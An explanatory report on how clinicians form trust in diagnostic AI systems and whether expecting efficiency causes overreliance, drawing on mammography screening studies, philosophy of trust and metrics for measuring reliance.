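# Trust in AI diagnostic systems: how it forms, and whether expecting efficiency leads clinicians to overrely

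## The question, and what accuracy and efficiency mean

Diagnostic AI is software that takes a patient's images, measurements or history and returns information to help with the diagnosis, such as a marked spot on a scan, a probability or a list of diseases to consider. A clinician then decides what to do with it, so the result for the patient depends both on how often the software is right and on what the clinician does when it is wrong. In *Why we should not mistake accuracy of medical AI for efficiency*, Jongsma, Sand and Milota (2024) asked how clinicians come to trust these systems, and whether the hope of saving time makes them trust too much. The worry has since spread beyond ethics journals. ECRI, a US healthcare safety group, ranked "navigating the AI diagnostic dilemma" first among its patient safety concerns for 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI-fueled misdiagnoses, rural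 care barriers are 2026's top patient safety threats*.

In Germany's breast cancer screening program, for example, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms, nearly all of which show no cancer. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women screened at 12 sites where radiologists could choose to use a viewer with AI support. The software scored every examination before anyone opened it and tagged the least suspicious ones, more than half, as "normal". A separate tab showed only these examinations, one after another, to let radiologists read them faster.

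Suppose a radiologist with a full worklist opens an examination from that tab, and it contains a cancer. The "normal" tag is wrong, but it looks the same as the correct tags on the examinations before it. In the group read with AI support, radiologists found 20 cancers in examinations tagged "normal". Nobody could yet count the cancers they missed, because those come to light only later, through symptoms or at the next screening round.

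### What the software does, and when the clinician sees it

Most authorised systems work on images. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 authorisations by the US Food and Drug Administration up to the end of 2025, including 331 in that year. Radiology accounted for 77.5% of those granted from 2023 to 2025. Lee and Youn point out that authorisation does not mean hospitals have adopted a system. Some image systems do detection, scanning the whole image and marking suspicious areas. Others classify what someone has already found, for example by labelling a lung nodule benign or malignant.

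Risk scores are another kind. They turn a patient's data into a number, such as the likelihood of sepsis. *Understanding the AI Wave* (Biro and Salvador, 2025) describes early sepsis prediction as commonplace in US hospitals. Large language models differ from both because they write text instead of choosing from a fixed set of outputs, so they can propose a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that might explain a patient's symptoms. Primary care physicians interviewed for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* often used them for this. One Dutch physician had no idea what was wrong with a very ill 60-year-old woman. The model named a rare systemic disease, the physician looked it up in a guidebook, and the answer was right.

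The AI's output can arrive before, during or after the clinician's own reading. Fujioka, Tsukada and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography*, call these the first-reader, concurrent-reader and second-reader approaches. The German "normal" tag arrives before the reading, as does the output of triage software that moves a suspected brain haemorrhage to the top of the worklist, one of the uses surveyed in *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*. A concurrent system shows its marks while the radiologist is looking. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a procedure in which the output came after human readers had reached their decision without seeing it. If they had decided against recalling a woman but the software had flagged her for recall, a panel of senior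 readers looked again. German trainees in general practice, interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, described doing something similar on their own initiative, working out a diagnosis first and then putting the case to a language model.

The order matters because a clinician who has already committed to a reading can compare the output with it. The German viewer uses both orders. Besides the "normal" tag, it has a "safety net", an alert that appears only after the radiologist has marked as unsuspicious an examination that the AI rates highly suspicious. Eisemann and colleagues argue that this timing limits automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. They write that the "normal" tag "may exploit automation bias", and they count this as a possible benefit because radiologists may then call back fewer healthy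 women.

### Accuracy

Accuracy is how often a system's output is right, but in medicine a single percentage rarely captures it. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports a sensitivity of 85.2% and a specificity of 79.5% for one commercial mammography system. Image software typically produces a score, and lowering the threshold for flagging a scan raises sensitivity but reduces specificity, because the software catches more cancers but also flags more healthy women.

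Neither figure answers the question that a clinician has in front of the screen, which is whether this particular output is right. For that one needs the predictive values. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease; the negative predictive value is the share of cleared people who do not. Both depend on prevalence, the share of the people tested who have the disease. Radiologists in the German study diagnosed cancer in 6.2 women per 1,000, so a prevalence of 0.6% is realistic for screening. Suppose that a system with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 80% reads the mammograms of 10,000 such women:

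| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 51 | 1,988 | 2,039 |
| Cleared | 9 | 7,952 | 7,961 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

Only 51 of the 2,039 alarms are real, a positive predictive value of 2.5%. In general:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

In a group where 95 of 220 women have cancer, the mix that the researchers assembled for their experiment, the same system flags 81 women with cancer and 25 without, so its positive predictive value is 76%. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* gives the general rule that sensitivity and specificity are usually taken as stable for a given test, while predictive values change with prevalence. The positive predictive value is also low with a human as the first of two readers when cancer is rare. When the researchers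 reweighted their results to a prevalence of 0.6%, it was 3.0% with a human first reader and 2.7% with AI in that role.

The bottom row of results matters more for the radiologist with the full worklist. Of the 7,961 women cleared, 7,952 are free of cancer, so "no finding" is right 99.9% of the time, but the system has missed 9 of the 60 cancers. A program that printed "no finding" for everybody would be right 99.4% of the time and would miss all 60. In the German study, the radiologists found 45 cancers among 262,055 examinations that the software had classed as normal, with or without the tag on display, or about one in 5,800. A radiologist could work for months without meeting such a cancer and would learn from experience that the tag is reliable. The tag does have a high negative predictive value, but this experience is a poor guide to the system's sensitivity.

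Published figures also differ in what they measure. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) summarises a randomised trial of mammography screening in which sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. These figures cover the whole screening process, including the radiologists. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports on Google's mammography system alone. With 39 months of follow-up, the system's sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. The difference between 80.5% and 54.1% therefore doesn't show that one AI system is much better than the other.

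### Efficiency and effectiveness

In this report, efficiency means the same or better care for less time, staff or money. I specify the quality of care because much of the research leaves it out. *Definition and understanding of "efficiency" in healthcare provision research* (Lötscher-Stamm and Lenzin, 2024) reviewed 389 studies and found that 77.3% of the definitions were never stated, so readers had to infer them from the measurements. Only 30.3% of the studies included quality of care or health outcomes in the measurement. If efficiency is measured only as outputs per input, a radiologist who reads twice as many mammograms an hour counts as twice as efficient, even if the radiologist misses more cancers.

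Effectiveness is a separate concept, and sources define it differently. The standard terms in clinical epidemiology come from Archie Cochrane. *Can it work?* (Haynes, 1999) defines an intervention as effective if it does more good than harm under the usual circumstances of practice, and defines its efficiency as its effect in relation to the resources it uses. Jongsma and colleagues use the terms more loosely, with effectiveness meaning getting more done and efficiency meaning doing it with fewer resources. They draw on the historian Edward Tenner, whose definition of efficiency centers on producing goods, services or information "with a minimum of waste" (quoted in RealClearBooks' *The Efficiency Paradox*, 2018).

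The German study shows why the words are worth distinguishing under either usage. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without, which is a gain in effectiveness. But two radiologists still read every examination, and the study did not directly assess how much work the software could save them.

### Why accuracy does not settle efficiency

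Jongsma and colleagues begin by criticizing medical researchers who show that an AI system is accurate and then write that it will cut costs, relieve staff shortages or prevent burnout. Some of these researchers treat "accuracy" and "efficiency" as synonyms. Jongsma and colleagues accept that AI must be accurate to be brought into the clinic, but deny that accuracy is sufficient for efficiency.

Part of their case is that the usual accounts leave out some of the work. Data scientists, engineers and clinicians build and validate the system. Radiology and pathology systems then need a steady supply of images that experts annotate, possibly in a separate program and on top of their ordinary reporting. IT staff have to keep everything running and watch for drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change. For example, when Google's system was trialled at 12 sites in the UK's National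 Health Service, the incoming data differed enough from the earlier data that its thresholds needed recalibrating. Clinicians must also learn to use the software, watch for biased or invented outputs, and stay able to read images without it.

Making each task faster can also increase the total work across a system, and the paper's example is email. An email takes less time than a letter, but people write so many more of them that they now spend longer on correspondence than before. Similarly, an accurate and readily available AI might lead institutions to recommend more testing, which would give clinicians more work.

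The last part concerns the users. A clinician who cannot operate an accurate system gains nothing from it. Clinicians who trust the system too little may order needless tests to settle doubts about its output. Trusting it too much may save time at first but later lead to mistakes and harm to patients.

The argument is logically sound, since one accurate system that saves no work is enough to prove it. It is weaker as a forecast. The commentary is short and has no measurements of its own, and the labour of building a system is spread over every examination the system reads, so listing that labour does not show that total work goes up. The commentary also counts an early report from MASAI, a randomised trial of AI in mammography screening, among the papers that infer efficiency from accuracy. This seems a little unfair, because MASAI used AI to decide whether an examination needed one reader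 or two, and Eisemann and colleagues cite it for a reduction in reading workload. It is still doubtful that fewer readings mean less work overall, and here the commentary has some support from Norway. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* estimates that halving the screen-reading there would have only a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload.

### From expected efficiency to missed errors

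The commentary ends by calling for research on trust: "How does trust in these systems emerge and what are its consequences?" The authors go on: "Is the expectation of efficiency a cause of (unwarranted) trust in AI systems", and does that trust bring about the overreliance they had described, in which clinicians uncritically adopt wrong advice? They offer this as an open question. Spelled out, the suspicion is a chain with four links:

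1. Clinicians expect the system to save them time.
2. The expectation raises their trust in its output beyond what the evidence supports.
3. Because they trust the output, they check it less.
4. Errors that they would otherwise have caught get through.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. The expectation of efficiency appears in *Effects of artificial intelligence implementation on efficiency in medical imaging*, which opens with the claim that AI will significantly reduce the workload of health professionals. But a trainee who works out a diagnosis and then consults a language model has added a step, and may be hoping for a better answer rather than a faster one.

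The second link is the least obvious, because a clinician can believe that software is quick without believing that it is right. A radiologist could find the "normal" tab convenient and still think poorly of the tag. Perhaps the confusion of accuracy with efficiency also works in reverse, and clinicians who hear that a system is efficient assume it is accurate. This is a guess and would need to be tested.

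The evidence for the third link is hard to interpret. Radiologists in the German study spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged "normal" and 30 seconds on those with neither tag nor alert. They may have been checking the tagged images less, but those images may also have been easier to read. The researchers could not time anyone reading without AI, so we can't tell from these times how much each explanation contributed.

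Radiologists found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 "normal" examinations in the AI group and 2.3 per 10,000 in the control group, where the software had made the same classification but neither reader reported in the AI viewer. One would expect this difference if the tag made radiologists less careful, but it rests on 20 cancers against 25, and the examinations were not randomly assigned. Radiologists could already see the tag in the worklist when they chose a viewer, and the AI viewer for a time lacked a zoom function useful for suspicious cases, so they may have read the doubtful examinations in another viewer. The researchers also calculated that if no one had read the "normal" examinations at all, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group. With a system this accurate, on this task, radiologists could check much less before many additional cancers went undetected,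 at least among those that screening finds.

Expecting efficiency could also lead clinicians to overrely on AI without raising their trust in it. Biro and Salvador, in their brief for AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, note that people rely on automation more when they are short of time, and that clinicians may have to review AI output less carefully to get the promised relief. They also observe that clinicians who check every AI decision may save no time at all. On this account, the radiologist with the full worklist need not think highly of the "normal" tag, and may skip a careful second look only because it would take up the time the tag was supposed to free.

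## Trust, reliance and overreliance: definitions and measures

Trust is what clinicians think of a system, and reliance is what they do with its output. Researchers who study automation made this distinction long before hospitals bought diagnostic AI, because pilots, ships' crews and factory workers had already had similar problems with automated systems.

### Attitude and behaviour

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable to it. In diagnosis, trust is a clinician's attitude that the system will help them reach the right diagnosis when they cannot be sure of it themselves. A doctor who can plainly see a broken bone does not need to trust the software that circles it. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the system's output shape the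 decision.

Other writers define trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or even as the state of being at risk. Lee and See prefer to define it as an attitude, based on a model by Ajzen and Fishbein in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow. A radiologist might read that a program rarely misses a fracture (a belief), come to feel that she can depend on it (trust), and decide to use it on tomorrow's list (an intention). Whether she then uses it also depends on her workload, her confidence in her own judgement and how awkward the program is to open. Researchers who defined trust as the behaviour itself would attribute the effects of these other factors to trust.

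Clinicians' attitudes toward a diagnostic system can differ greatly from how they use it. For example, a hypothetical dermatologist has a low opinion of the software that labels moles in his clinic, but when he is forty minutes behind, he accepts "benign" for his last three patients without getting out his magnifier. A hypothetical pathologist considers her cell-counting program better than her own eye, but she still counts one field by hand on every slide because she was taught to. She would report far more trust than he would on a questionnaire, yet she is more likely to catch an error.

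Lee and See report that people tend to rely on automation they trust and to reject automation they don't. But trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance", and they give time and effort as examples of factors that can intervene. Researchers therefore have to test the third link in the suspected chain, from more trust to less checking, and they can't do that by using how often clinicians follow the output as their measure of trust.

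Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and automation* (1997), defined misuse as overreliance on automation and disuse as neglecting or underusing it. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. For disuse, they cite paper-mill operators who undermined the benefits of automated controllers by rejecting them.

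Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, which multiply when designers set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the condition is. In the earlier example of 10,000 women screened for breast cancer, about 39 of every 40 alarms were false. A radiologist who learned to ignore them would also ignore the one that was correct. Parasuraman and Riley use the term "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a task without due regard for the effect on human performance. A hospital that installed reading software and immediately raised each radiologist's daily quota might be an example.

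In diagnosis, overreliance means following the system when it is wrong and the clinician could have done better without it. Underreliance means rejecting the system when it is right and the clinician is wrong. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Under these definitions, a junior doctor who agrees with software that missed a fracture has not overrelied on it if they would have missed the fracture anyway, because agreeing did the patient no extra harm.

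### What warrants trust

Trust is warranted when it matches the system's actual reliability for the task and is based on that reliability. These conditions are separate, since someone can trust a system the right amount for a bad reason.

Lee and See use the terms calibration, resolution and specificity to describe how well trust matches a system's capability. Trust is well calibrated when its level corresponds to what the system can do; overtrust is trust above that level, and distrust is trust below it. Resolution is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability. A clinician who trusts a program that is right 70% of the time about as much as one that is right 95% of the time has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or to the system as a whole. For example, the German mammography viewer has both a "normal" tag and a "safety net" alert,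 and a radiologist could reasonably trust one more than the other.

It is harder to say what the trust should rest on, because nobody can follow a deep-learning system's computation from image to output. Jongsma, whose 2024 commentary raised the question about efficiency, had argued earlier that this opacity need not be an obstacle to trust. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) first criticize the usual remedy of making the system transparent. Suppose that a hospital has an opaque program that classifies skin cancers, and adds a second program that displays which features of a mole drove each result. Even if the display looks convincing, the dermatologist needs a reason to believe that it shows what the first program did, because the second program might leave out relevant variables or group them misleadingly. To rule this out, somebody would have to make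 the second program transparent as well, and that explanation would need to be checked in the same way.

Durán and Jongsma look for reasons outside the program instead. Their position, computational reliabilism, is that people may believe a system's results because a process that is right most of the time produced them. They take over four indicators that a process is of this kind:

1. Verification and validation: developers have compared the program's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
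2. Robustness analysis: researchers have examined whether a result reflects core features of the model or is an artefact of, say, a poor idealisation.
3. A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations.
4. The judgement of experts in the field.

Their example is an imaginary program that calculates chemotherapy doses. If it does well on the indicators, staff have good reason to believe that a given dose is right, even though they can't explain how the program arrived at it. They point out that physicians already answer for their use of MRI scanners without fully understanding how the scanners work.

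On this account, justified belief in a system's result is necessary for acting on it but not sufficient, so a system's reliability doesn't by itself mean that physicians should do whatever it recommends. For example, a program might correctly detect a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Some physicians would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because of the side effects. Both groups believe the program and put safety first.

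I think the argument against demanding transparency succeeds, at least against the idea that an on-screen explanation is enough to justify trust. The argument that a good record justifies trust leaves more open, because a record supports a belief about the system's outputs in general and the clinician has to decide about one of them. A radiologist could have excellent grounds for trusting an all-clear even when the scan contains one of the few cancers the system misses.

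Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, also argue that people may trust a trustworthy system too much or too little. They describe automation complacency, a tendency to overestimate the reliability of decision support, and ask whether transparency might offer some protection against it. They add that a reliable system can become unreliable when circumstances change. In their example, a program has learned to classify doubtful scans as serious cancer when the patient lives near a toxic factory. This is justified until the factory closes, but five years later the program is overdiagnosing people from that postcode. The error is hard to notice because patients who had unnecessary operations look much like patients whom the operation saved.

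Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Response to our reviewers*, answer that their list of indicators was never complete and could include, for instance, a measure of the system's own uncertainty. They also say that physicians must at least be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and whether the input data are good, and should be aware of any decline in their own skills, partly to prevent overreliance. I think the factory example calls for a recent, local track record, which computational reliabilism can accommodate. The remark about physicians is the larger concession, because if using a reliable system safely still requires someone to assess its output critically, any estimate of what the system saves should account for that person's time.

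Validation also depends on someone deciding what the right answers were. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) uses the example of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer whose diagnostic criteria require at least 10% of bone marrow cells to be clonal plasma cells. Experienced haematologists disagree about which borderline cells are plasma cells. If developers settle these disagreements by majority vote, the labels no longer record them. A test accuracy of 94% then means that the program agrees with a particular group of labellers 94% of the time, so trust based on that figure can be no better founded than their labels.

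### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Some philosophers would reject talk of trust in AI altogether. In *Limits of trust in medical AI*, Hatherley (2020) argues that AI systems can be reliable and people can rely on them, but that they can't be trusted or trustworthy. The argument draws on accounts of trust between persons. As Mainz summarises it in *Medical AI*, a patient who trusts a clinician places her under a moral obligation to do what the patient has entrusted to her, whereas software can't have obligations. Hatherley worries that if patients must depend on AI for medical decisions, there could be less trust in clinical relationships.

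Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2020), in *Trust does not need to be human*, reply that this conclusion follows only if one assumes that trust is something between humans. They propose a layered account that also fits machines, in which trusting a medical AI means relying on it with little monitoring or control. Someone may be willing to rely on a system without thinking about it, or only after assessing how reliable it is for the task. In the fullest form of trust, earlier assessments have turned out well and the person no longer makes new ones.

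The reply shows that a usable concept of trust applies to software. It doesn't show that Hatherley has misdescribed trust between people, and a colleague who lets you down does seem different from a scanner that breaks. The question about overreliance, though, depends little on whether "trust" is the right word for software. Anyone persuaded by Hatherley can read "confidence in the system's reliability" wherever "trust" appears, without making the suspected chain from expected efficiency to missed errors any more or less plausible.

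Ferrario and colleagues' definition is harder to use here because it treats trusting a system as relying on it with little monitoring. Clinicians who trust a system more would then check it less by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. With Lee and See's definition, experiments can test whether trust reduces checking, which is a good reason to use it.

Starke and Ienca, in *Misplaced Trust and Distrust* (2024), try to get round the dispute by asking when trust goes wrong. They treat trust as handing a system discretion over some medical task on the basis of an assessment of the system, an idea they take from the philosopher Philip Nickel. A person can trust or distrust, the system can deserve trust or not, and the person's reason can be good or bad. This makes eight cases, which they illustrate roughly as follows:

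| | Good reason | Bad reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts a trustworthy system | It has a sound record and proper validation | It is convenient to use |
| Trusts an untrustworthy system | One recommendation agreed with the guidelines | The developer advertised it aggressively |
| Distrusts a trustworthy system | It once gave dangerous, outlying advice | Antisemitic beliefs about the company's head |
| Distrusts an untrustworthy system | Its training data came only from other populations | An unfounded belief that the company's head belongs to a secret cabal |

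Only the top left and bottom left cases are unproblematic. The top right case closely resembles what Jongsma, Sand and Milota suspect of clinicians who expect AI to save time. The system is good, the user trusts it, and the patient gets the right drug. Starke and Ienca still object. They argue that a person who trusts a good system without scrutiny is likely to do the same with a bad one later.

A clinician's reason for trusting a program can matter even when someone else has vetted it. Few clinicians can evaluate validation data, and Starke and Ienca accept that a regulator's approval may stand in for a personal assessment. If a hospital vets everything it buys, a doctor who trusts whatever is convenient may never encounter a bad system. But a good system can deteriorate after it is vetted, as with the factory that closed. A clinician who trusted the program for its record has a reason to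 stop when that record worsens, whereas one who trusted it for its convenience does not, because it is as convenient as ever.

### Automation bias and its neighbours

Automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself, leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong output, for example when a physician prescribes an antibiotic because the software has wrongly reported pneumonia. An omission error is missing something because the system failed to flag it. A radiologist might look only at the regions the software has marked and overlook a tumour elsewhere. A wrong "normal" tag on a mammogram leads to an error with features of both, because the radiologist misses a cancer but has also accepted an explicit false statement. It is a commission error if errors are classified by what the software displayed.

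Automation bias describes how someone reaches a decision, while overreliance depends on how the decision turns out. A doctor who accepts the software's diagnosis without looking at the scan shows automation bias even when the software is right. Another doctor might study the scan, weigh the software's wrong suggestion against the other evidence and find it persuasive. She has overrelied on the software, but she hasn't shown automation bias, because she weighed the evidence.

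Two other biases produce similar errors. Anchoring is giving too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. For example, a radiologist who would have measured a lung nodule at 6 mm might measure it at 8 mm after seeing software report 9 mm. She measured the nodule herself, but the software's number influenced her result, and a number in the referral letter might have had the same effect. Confirmation bias is selective attention to evidence that fits what one already believes. A physician who suspects pneumonia, and sees it among five diagnoses from a language model, may read the paragraph on pneumonia and skip the one on pulmonary embolism. She could then reach the wrong diagnosis even if the model's output was entirely correct.

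In principle, experiments can separate automation bias, anchoring and confirmation bias. Attributing the same suggestion to a colleague instead of a machine should weaken automation bias but leave anchoring unchanged. If the clinician commits to an answer before seeing the output, the output can no longer be the first anchor. Confirmation bias should show up in what she reads and for how long. In practice, the boundaries are less clear. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, an experiment with 28 pathology experts, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) treat anchoring on a machine's advice as a facet of automation bias, but confirmation bias as a distinct mechanism. A clinician can also anchor on her own first reading. Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini call this self-anchoring bias in *Calibrating Reliance* (2026), and it leads to underreliance.

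### Counting errors of reliance

A hypothetical clinician diagnoses 100 cases alone, then sees the AI's answer to each and gives a final answer. She never changes her answer when she and the AI were both right or both wrong.

| | Cases | She switches to the AI's answer | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 58 | 0 | 58 |
| Only the clinician right | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| Only the AI right | 22 | 11 | 11 |
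| Both wrong | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 14 | 78 |

On her own, the clinician is right in 58 + 12 = 70 cases, and the AI is right in 58 + 22 = 80. With the AI's advice she is right in 78, so it has helped her, but she would have done slightly better by copying it every time. In 3 cases, wrong advice led her to abandon a correct first judgement. Researchers call these accepted negative consultations. They are the most direct sign of overreliance, because she had already reached the right answer without the system.

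How common was it? The answer depends on what one divides by:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance, where only the clinician was right | 3 ÷ 12 | 25% |
| Overreliance, among all cases | 3 ÷ 100 | 3% |
| Underreliance, where only the AI was right | 11 ÷ 22 | 50% |
| Underreliance, among all cases | 11 ÷ 100 | 11% |

Both overreliance figures are correct, but they have different denominators. The 25% is the share of cases in which the clinician gives up a correct judgment when the AI contradicts it with a wrong answer. The 3% measures the resulting harm across her whole caseload, and it would fall if the AI made fewer mistakes, even if she became no more careful. Published studies use both denominators. Rosbach and colleagues, for instance, divide by all AI-assisted evaluations to reach their rate of 7%, so comparing it with a 25% rate of the first kind would not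 show that pathologists are cautious.

Rates over all cases also depend on how the researchers chose the cases. In a wrong-advice experiment, researchers deliberately make some of the AI output wrong, often much more than would be wrong in a working clinic. Suppose our clinician took part in an experiment where she was right and the AI wrong in 40 of 100 cases. If she were just as ready to give way as before, she would abandon 10 right answers, and the rate over all cases would rise from 3% to 10%.

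In many experiments, clinicians see the AI's answer from the start, so researchers never record their first judgement. The researchers can see only that the final answer was wrong when the AI was wrong. In the example, this happens in 11 of the AI's 20 errors (55%), but in 8 of those 11 the clinician would have been wrong anyway. Researchers can account for this by having a comparison group read the same cases without AI. Similar clinicians working alone would get 8 of the 20 wrong (40%), so the wrong advice can explain the difference of 15 percentage points.

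A low rate of overreliance also doesn't guarantee good diagnosis. If the clinician ignored the AI, her overreliance would be zero and she would be right in 70 cases. If she always followed it, her overreliance would be 100% by the first measure and she would be right in 80. To reach 92, the most that these two sets of answers allow, she would have to distinguish the 12 cases where only she is right from the 22 where only the AI is. A clinician who knows that the AI is right more often than she is, and who has nothing else to go on in a given case, has good reason to follow it. She will overrely in some cases, but her trust may still be fully warranted. So a count of accepted wrong advice can't by itself show that clinicians trust a system too much.

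### Measuring a shift in an estimate

Some diagnostic answers are quantities. The experts in the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with a prediction from an AI. Researchers who study advice express the influence of such a prediction as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

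A pathologist who first estimates 40%, sees an AI prediction of 60% and settles on 50% has moved halfway towards the advice, so her weight of advice is (50 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40) = 0.5. A value of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier findings that people move about 30% of the way towards outside advice on average, although moving halfway would generally be rational if the advice is well intentioned and independent of their own estimate. In one study of general practitioners who used AI to assess cancer risk, the mean weight of advice was about 0.54.

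The weight of advice measures reliance, but finding overreliance also requires the true value, which the formula doesn't contain. If 60% of the cells are tumour cells, the pathologist moved too little, and if the truth is 40%, she should have kept her first estimate. The formula also divides by zero when the first estimate equals the advice. A pathologist who moves away from the advice, from 40 to 30, gets −0.5, and one who overshoots to 70 gets 1.5. Researchers often clip such values to the range from 0 to 1, which can hide how strongly some people reacted.

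Another version avoids values outside the range by using absolute distances:

relative reliance = |final − initial| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − initial|)

The example again gives 10 ÷ (10 + 10) = 0.5, but this measure doesn't distinguish moving towards the advice from moving away from it. A pathologist who moves from 40 to 45, towards the advice, scores 5 ÷ (15 + 5) = 0.25, and one who moves from 40 to 30, away from it, also scores 10 ÷ (30 + 10) = 0.25.

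To count accepted negative consultations when estimates are percentages, researchers need a rule for when an estimate is correct. Rosbach and colleagues used a threshold of 25% tumour cells, which direct DNA sequencing requires, and counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side as the true value. This threshold is clinically sensible, but a small shift near 25% can count as an error while a large shift elsewhere does not. If the true value is 30%, going from 30% to 24% on bad advice is an error, but if the true value is 80%, going from 80% to 40% is not. The time between the two readings also matters, because pathologists may give a different estimate for the same image two weeks later even without AI.

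### A single score for appropriate reliance

Cabitza and colleagues wanted a single number that a hospital could use to judge whether its clinicians use a system well. They pooled six experiments with more than 300 medical professionals, who read knee MRI scans, spinal X-rays, ECGs and three kinds of endoscopy images. Participants always recorded their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. In five of the six experiments, the AI was 78% or 80% accurate.

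Each case gets a three-digit code for the first human decision, the AI's advice and the final decision, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. An accepted negative consultation is 100, because the clinician was right, the AI was wrong and the final answer was wrong. Sticking to a wrong answer against correct advice is 010. The appropriate reliance score is then:

appropriate reliance = (N011 + N101 + N001 + N000 with lower confidence + N111 with higher confidence) ÷ all cases

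N011, for example, is the number of cases in which the clinician was wrong at first and switched to the AI's right answer. Cases in which the clinician and the AI were both right count only if the clinician became more confident, and cases in which both were wrong count only if the clinician became less confident.

Diagnostic accuracy rose by 1 to 9 percentage points in all six settings, including two where the AI was less accurate than the average participant. Participants changed their answer only 28% of the time when the AI contradicted them. Rejecting correct advice did more harm than accepting wrong advice. When the AI correctly contradicted a wrong first answer, participants were about twice as likely to keep their answer as to change it. Cabitza and colleagues conclude that automation bias was negligible and that disuse is the bigger barrier.

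The evidence for stubbornness is good, but participants had all recorded an answer before seeing the AI's, which encourages stubbornness. We can infer little from it about systems such as the German "normal" tag, which radiologists see before giving their own answer.

"Negligible" is too strong. The paper scores automation bias as the logarithm of an odds ratio:

automation bias = ln { [N100 ÷ (N − N100)] ÷ [N101 ÷ (N − N101)] }

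N is the total number of cases. The score is zero when clinicians give in to wrong advice as often as they resist it, and negative when they resist more often. Our invented clinician, who gave in 3 times and resisted 9 times, scores about −1.2, although she abandoned a quarter of the right answers that the AI contradicted. The paper reports a pooled score of −1.83 in one place and −1.5 in another, which means that participants gave up roughly between one in seven and one in five of their right answers when the AI disagreed. A hospital would want to know about that rate, even though the score is negative.

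The pooled appropriate reliance score was 0.28, which is "poor" on the paper's scale. In most cases in such experiments, the clinician and the AI agree on the right answer. These cases add to the score only if the clinician's confidence rises, which is impossible for someone who already chose the top of the confidence scale. A score of 0.28 therefore doesn't mean that clinicians relied inappropriately in 72% of cases. If our clinician's confidence never changed, she would score (11 + 9) ÷ 100 = 0.20. A colleague with the same first answers who followed the AI in all 22 cases where it alone was right, and overruled it in all 12 where it alone was wrong, would score 0.34, which is "fair" on the paper's scale.

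## How clinicians come to trust a diagnostic system

Clinicians have some opinion of a diagnostic system before they see a single result from it. That opinion can shift with the patient in front of them, and again as they find out how the system's answers turned out. Hoff and Bashir (2015), who reviewed experiments on trust in automation, divided trust into three layers:

- Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, whatever the system.
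- Situational trust depends on circumstances such as workload, risk and the difficulty of the task, and on the person's own state, including self-confidence.
- Learned trust rests on what the person knows about the particular system. Some of it forms before first use, from the system's reputation or from experience with similar ones, and the rest comes from using it.

Lee and See distinguish trust based on a system's performance (what it does and how reliably), its process (how it works and whether the method suits the task) and its purpose (why its designers built it and whether people are using it for that). A clinician can be confident about one of these and doubtful about another.

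### From the first presentation to the hundredth case

Suppose a hospital holds a presentation for its emergency physicians on new software that flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. One physician generally likes new technology, so her dispositional trust is high before the presentation begins. The presenter describes the software's performance (a sensitivity of 95% at another hospital), its process (how it outlines the suspicious area), and its purpose (to help staff discharge patients faster at night).

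All of this contributes to her initial learned trust, but only the sensitivity figure measures how often the software catches a collapsed lung, and it comes from other patients. If the promise of speed makes her more inclined to believe the output, she has made the inference that Jongsma and colleagues suspect. The hospital could give her better evidence by letting her try the software on test cases chosen to show its strengths and weaknesses, as *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) suggests.

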